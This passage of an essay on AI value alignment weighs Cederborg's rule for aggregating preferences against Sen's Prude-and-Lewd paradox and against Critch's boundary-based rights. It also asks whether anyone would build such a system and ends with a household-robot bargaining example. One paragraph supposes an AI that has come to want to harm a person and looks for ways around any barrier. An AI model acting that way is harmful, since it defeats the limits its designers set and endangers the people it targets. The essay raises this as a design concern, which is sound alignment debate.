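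A person can also suffer because of a preference that isn't about her. A million people might want a reservoir where her house stands without any of them thinking about her. She would need property rights or a guaranteed share of resources to protect her. Cederborg allows for such protections, since he describes his rule as insufficient.

### Prude and Lewd under the rule

Sen's theorem, that even minimal personal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, still holds under Cederborg's rule. Suppose Lewd wants Prude to read the book because he would enjoy Prude's embarrassment, and Prude is disgusted by the thought of Lewd reading it. Neither wish comes from concern for the other man's well-being. If neither man approves of the other's wish, the system counts only what each wants for himself, so Lewd reads the book. The system avoids a cycle only by ignoring their shared preference for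 Prude to read it rather than Lewd.

Approval can restore that preference. If Prude lets the system count Lewd's wish, the total for "Prude reads" becomes −1 + 3 = 2, against 1 for "Lewd reads". Prude has the same reason to agree as he had to waive his right under Gibbard's rule. But among billions of people, some could buy or extract such consent from others. A poor man might let others' wishes about his life count in return for food.

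The conflict can also recur because of the other condition. If Prude sincerely believes that the book would corrupt Lewd, his objection is concern for Lewd's well-being, and it counts whether or not Lewd approves. The total for "Lewd reads" falls from 1 to −1. If Prude still doesn't let Lewd's wish count, the system favours the outcome in which no one reads, and Lewd loses his say over what he reads. Lewd's freedom would then depend, oddly, on Prude's motive.

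### Boundaries as a basis for rights

Critch thinks the boundaries around people and other living systems are more basic than preferences, so he would avoid sorting preferences by motive. Outsiders can often observe a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it, but they usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. He therefore avoids saying that people prefer to have their boundaries respected. He wants to identify boundaries first and then use them to define what others may do.

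In one of Critch's examples, an electrician may affect your home through the repairs you have agreed to, but she may not sneak in and unplug your heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. She also may not use a broken thermostat to send emails from your account. Agreeing to the repairs opens a boundary for that purpose only. Critch would like AI systems to help people within similar limits.

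This account deals more simply with the fanatics. Torturing heretics crosses their boundaries without consent, so the system needn't decide whether the fanatics are malicious or hope to save souls. The same goes for the inquisitor. Prude's disgust at Lewd's reading doesn't give Prude a claim either, since Lewd doesn't cross Prude's boundaries by reading in another room.

Boundaries don't answer every question about influence over what someone wants. A friend's advice and a fraudster's lies both reach a person as words. Measuring the flow of information wouldn't show which one the person had reason to welcome, and asking her would mean relying on her preferences again. Parents cross their children's boundaries every day to wash them and take them to the doctor, and nobody thinks they should wait for consent.

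Failures to help are another difficulty, because a farmer who ignores a stranger's heart attack crosses no boundary. A supporter of Critch's approach suggested that duties to help come from agreements added to the basic rule, such as a doctor's contract with her patient or a law that requires people to attempt a rescue. This explains the doctor's duty well but the farmer's less well, unless living under a law counts as agreeing to it.

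Cederborg has another reason to doubt that limits on actions are enough. A system that wanted to hurt someone could look for ways around any barrier, for example by harming whatever that person cared about most. What the system wants for a person may therefore matter more than what its designers have forbidden. Critch's approach seems safer against a system that means well but meddles, and Cederborg's against one that has come to want to do harm. A designer could use both, limiting what a system may do and also what it wants.

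### Will anyone build such a system?

Another critic replied to Cederborg that early systems of this power are unlikely to pursue the wishes of all humanity. The critic argued that developers will find it easier to build a system that follows instructions or accepts correction, and will prefer one that serves their own goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise doubted that a system serving everyone impartially would suit a company with investors. A reviewer of Cederborg's first post found the objection valuable but didn't expect a superintelligent system's goals to be nearly as tidy as the ones he analyses.

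Cederborg answered that an obedient system could be a step towards CEV rather than an alternative to it. Arbital itself recommends that the first advanced system do only limited tasks, and leaves CEV for later. Whoever controlled the first system would still have to decide what to build next, possibly in a hurry. Suppose the five permanent members of the UN Security Council controlled it and had agreed on a plan for a successor. If one of the five governments were about to lose power to a hostile movement, the others might launch the successor before anyone had finished checking it. Cederborg argued that an obedient system would be a poor substitute for this checking, because it couldn't recognise a bad objective unless people had already told it what made an objective bad.

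Researchers are also still interested in parliaments. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, recommend a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems and suggest ways to develop and test one. One could reply that nobody will build a parliamentary CEV soon. That is probably right, but it affects how urgent the problem is, not whether Cederborg has described it correctly.

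The problem can also arise on a smaller scale. Suppose five housemates share a household robot and bargain over what it does each evening. If they can't agree, they draw lots and the winner gives the orders. Four of them want it to cook food they like. The fifth wants it to ruin the others' dinner, which would leave each of them 10 points worse off. A one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of 2 points each, so each would do better to give up anything worth less than 2 to get his agreement, such as the best bedroom or a turn at choosing the film. If the house ignored anyone's wishes about another person's dinner unless that person approved, his wish to ruin their dinner would give him no extra bargaining power.
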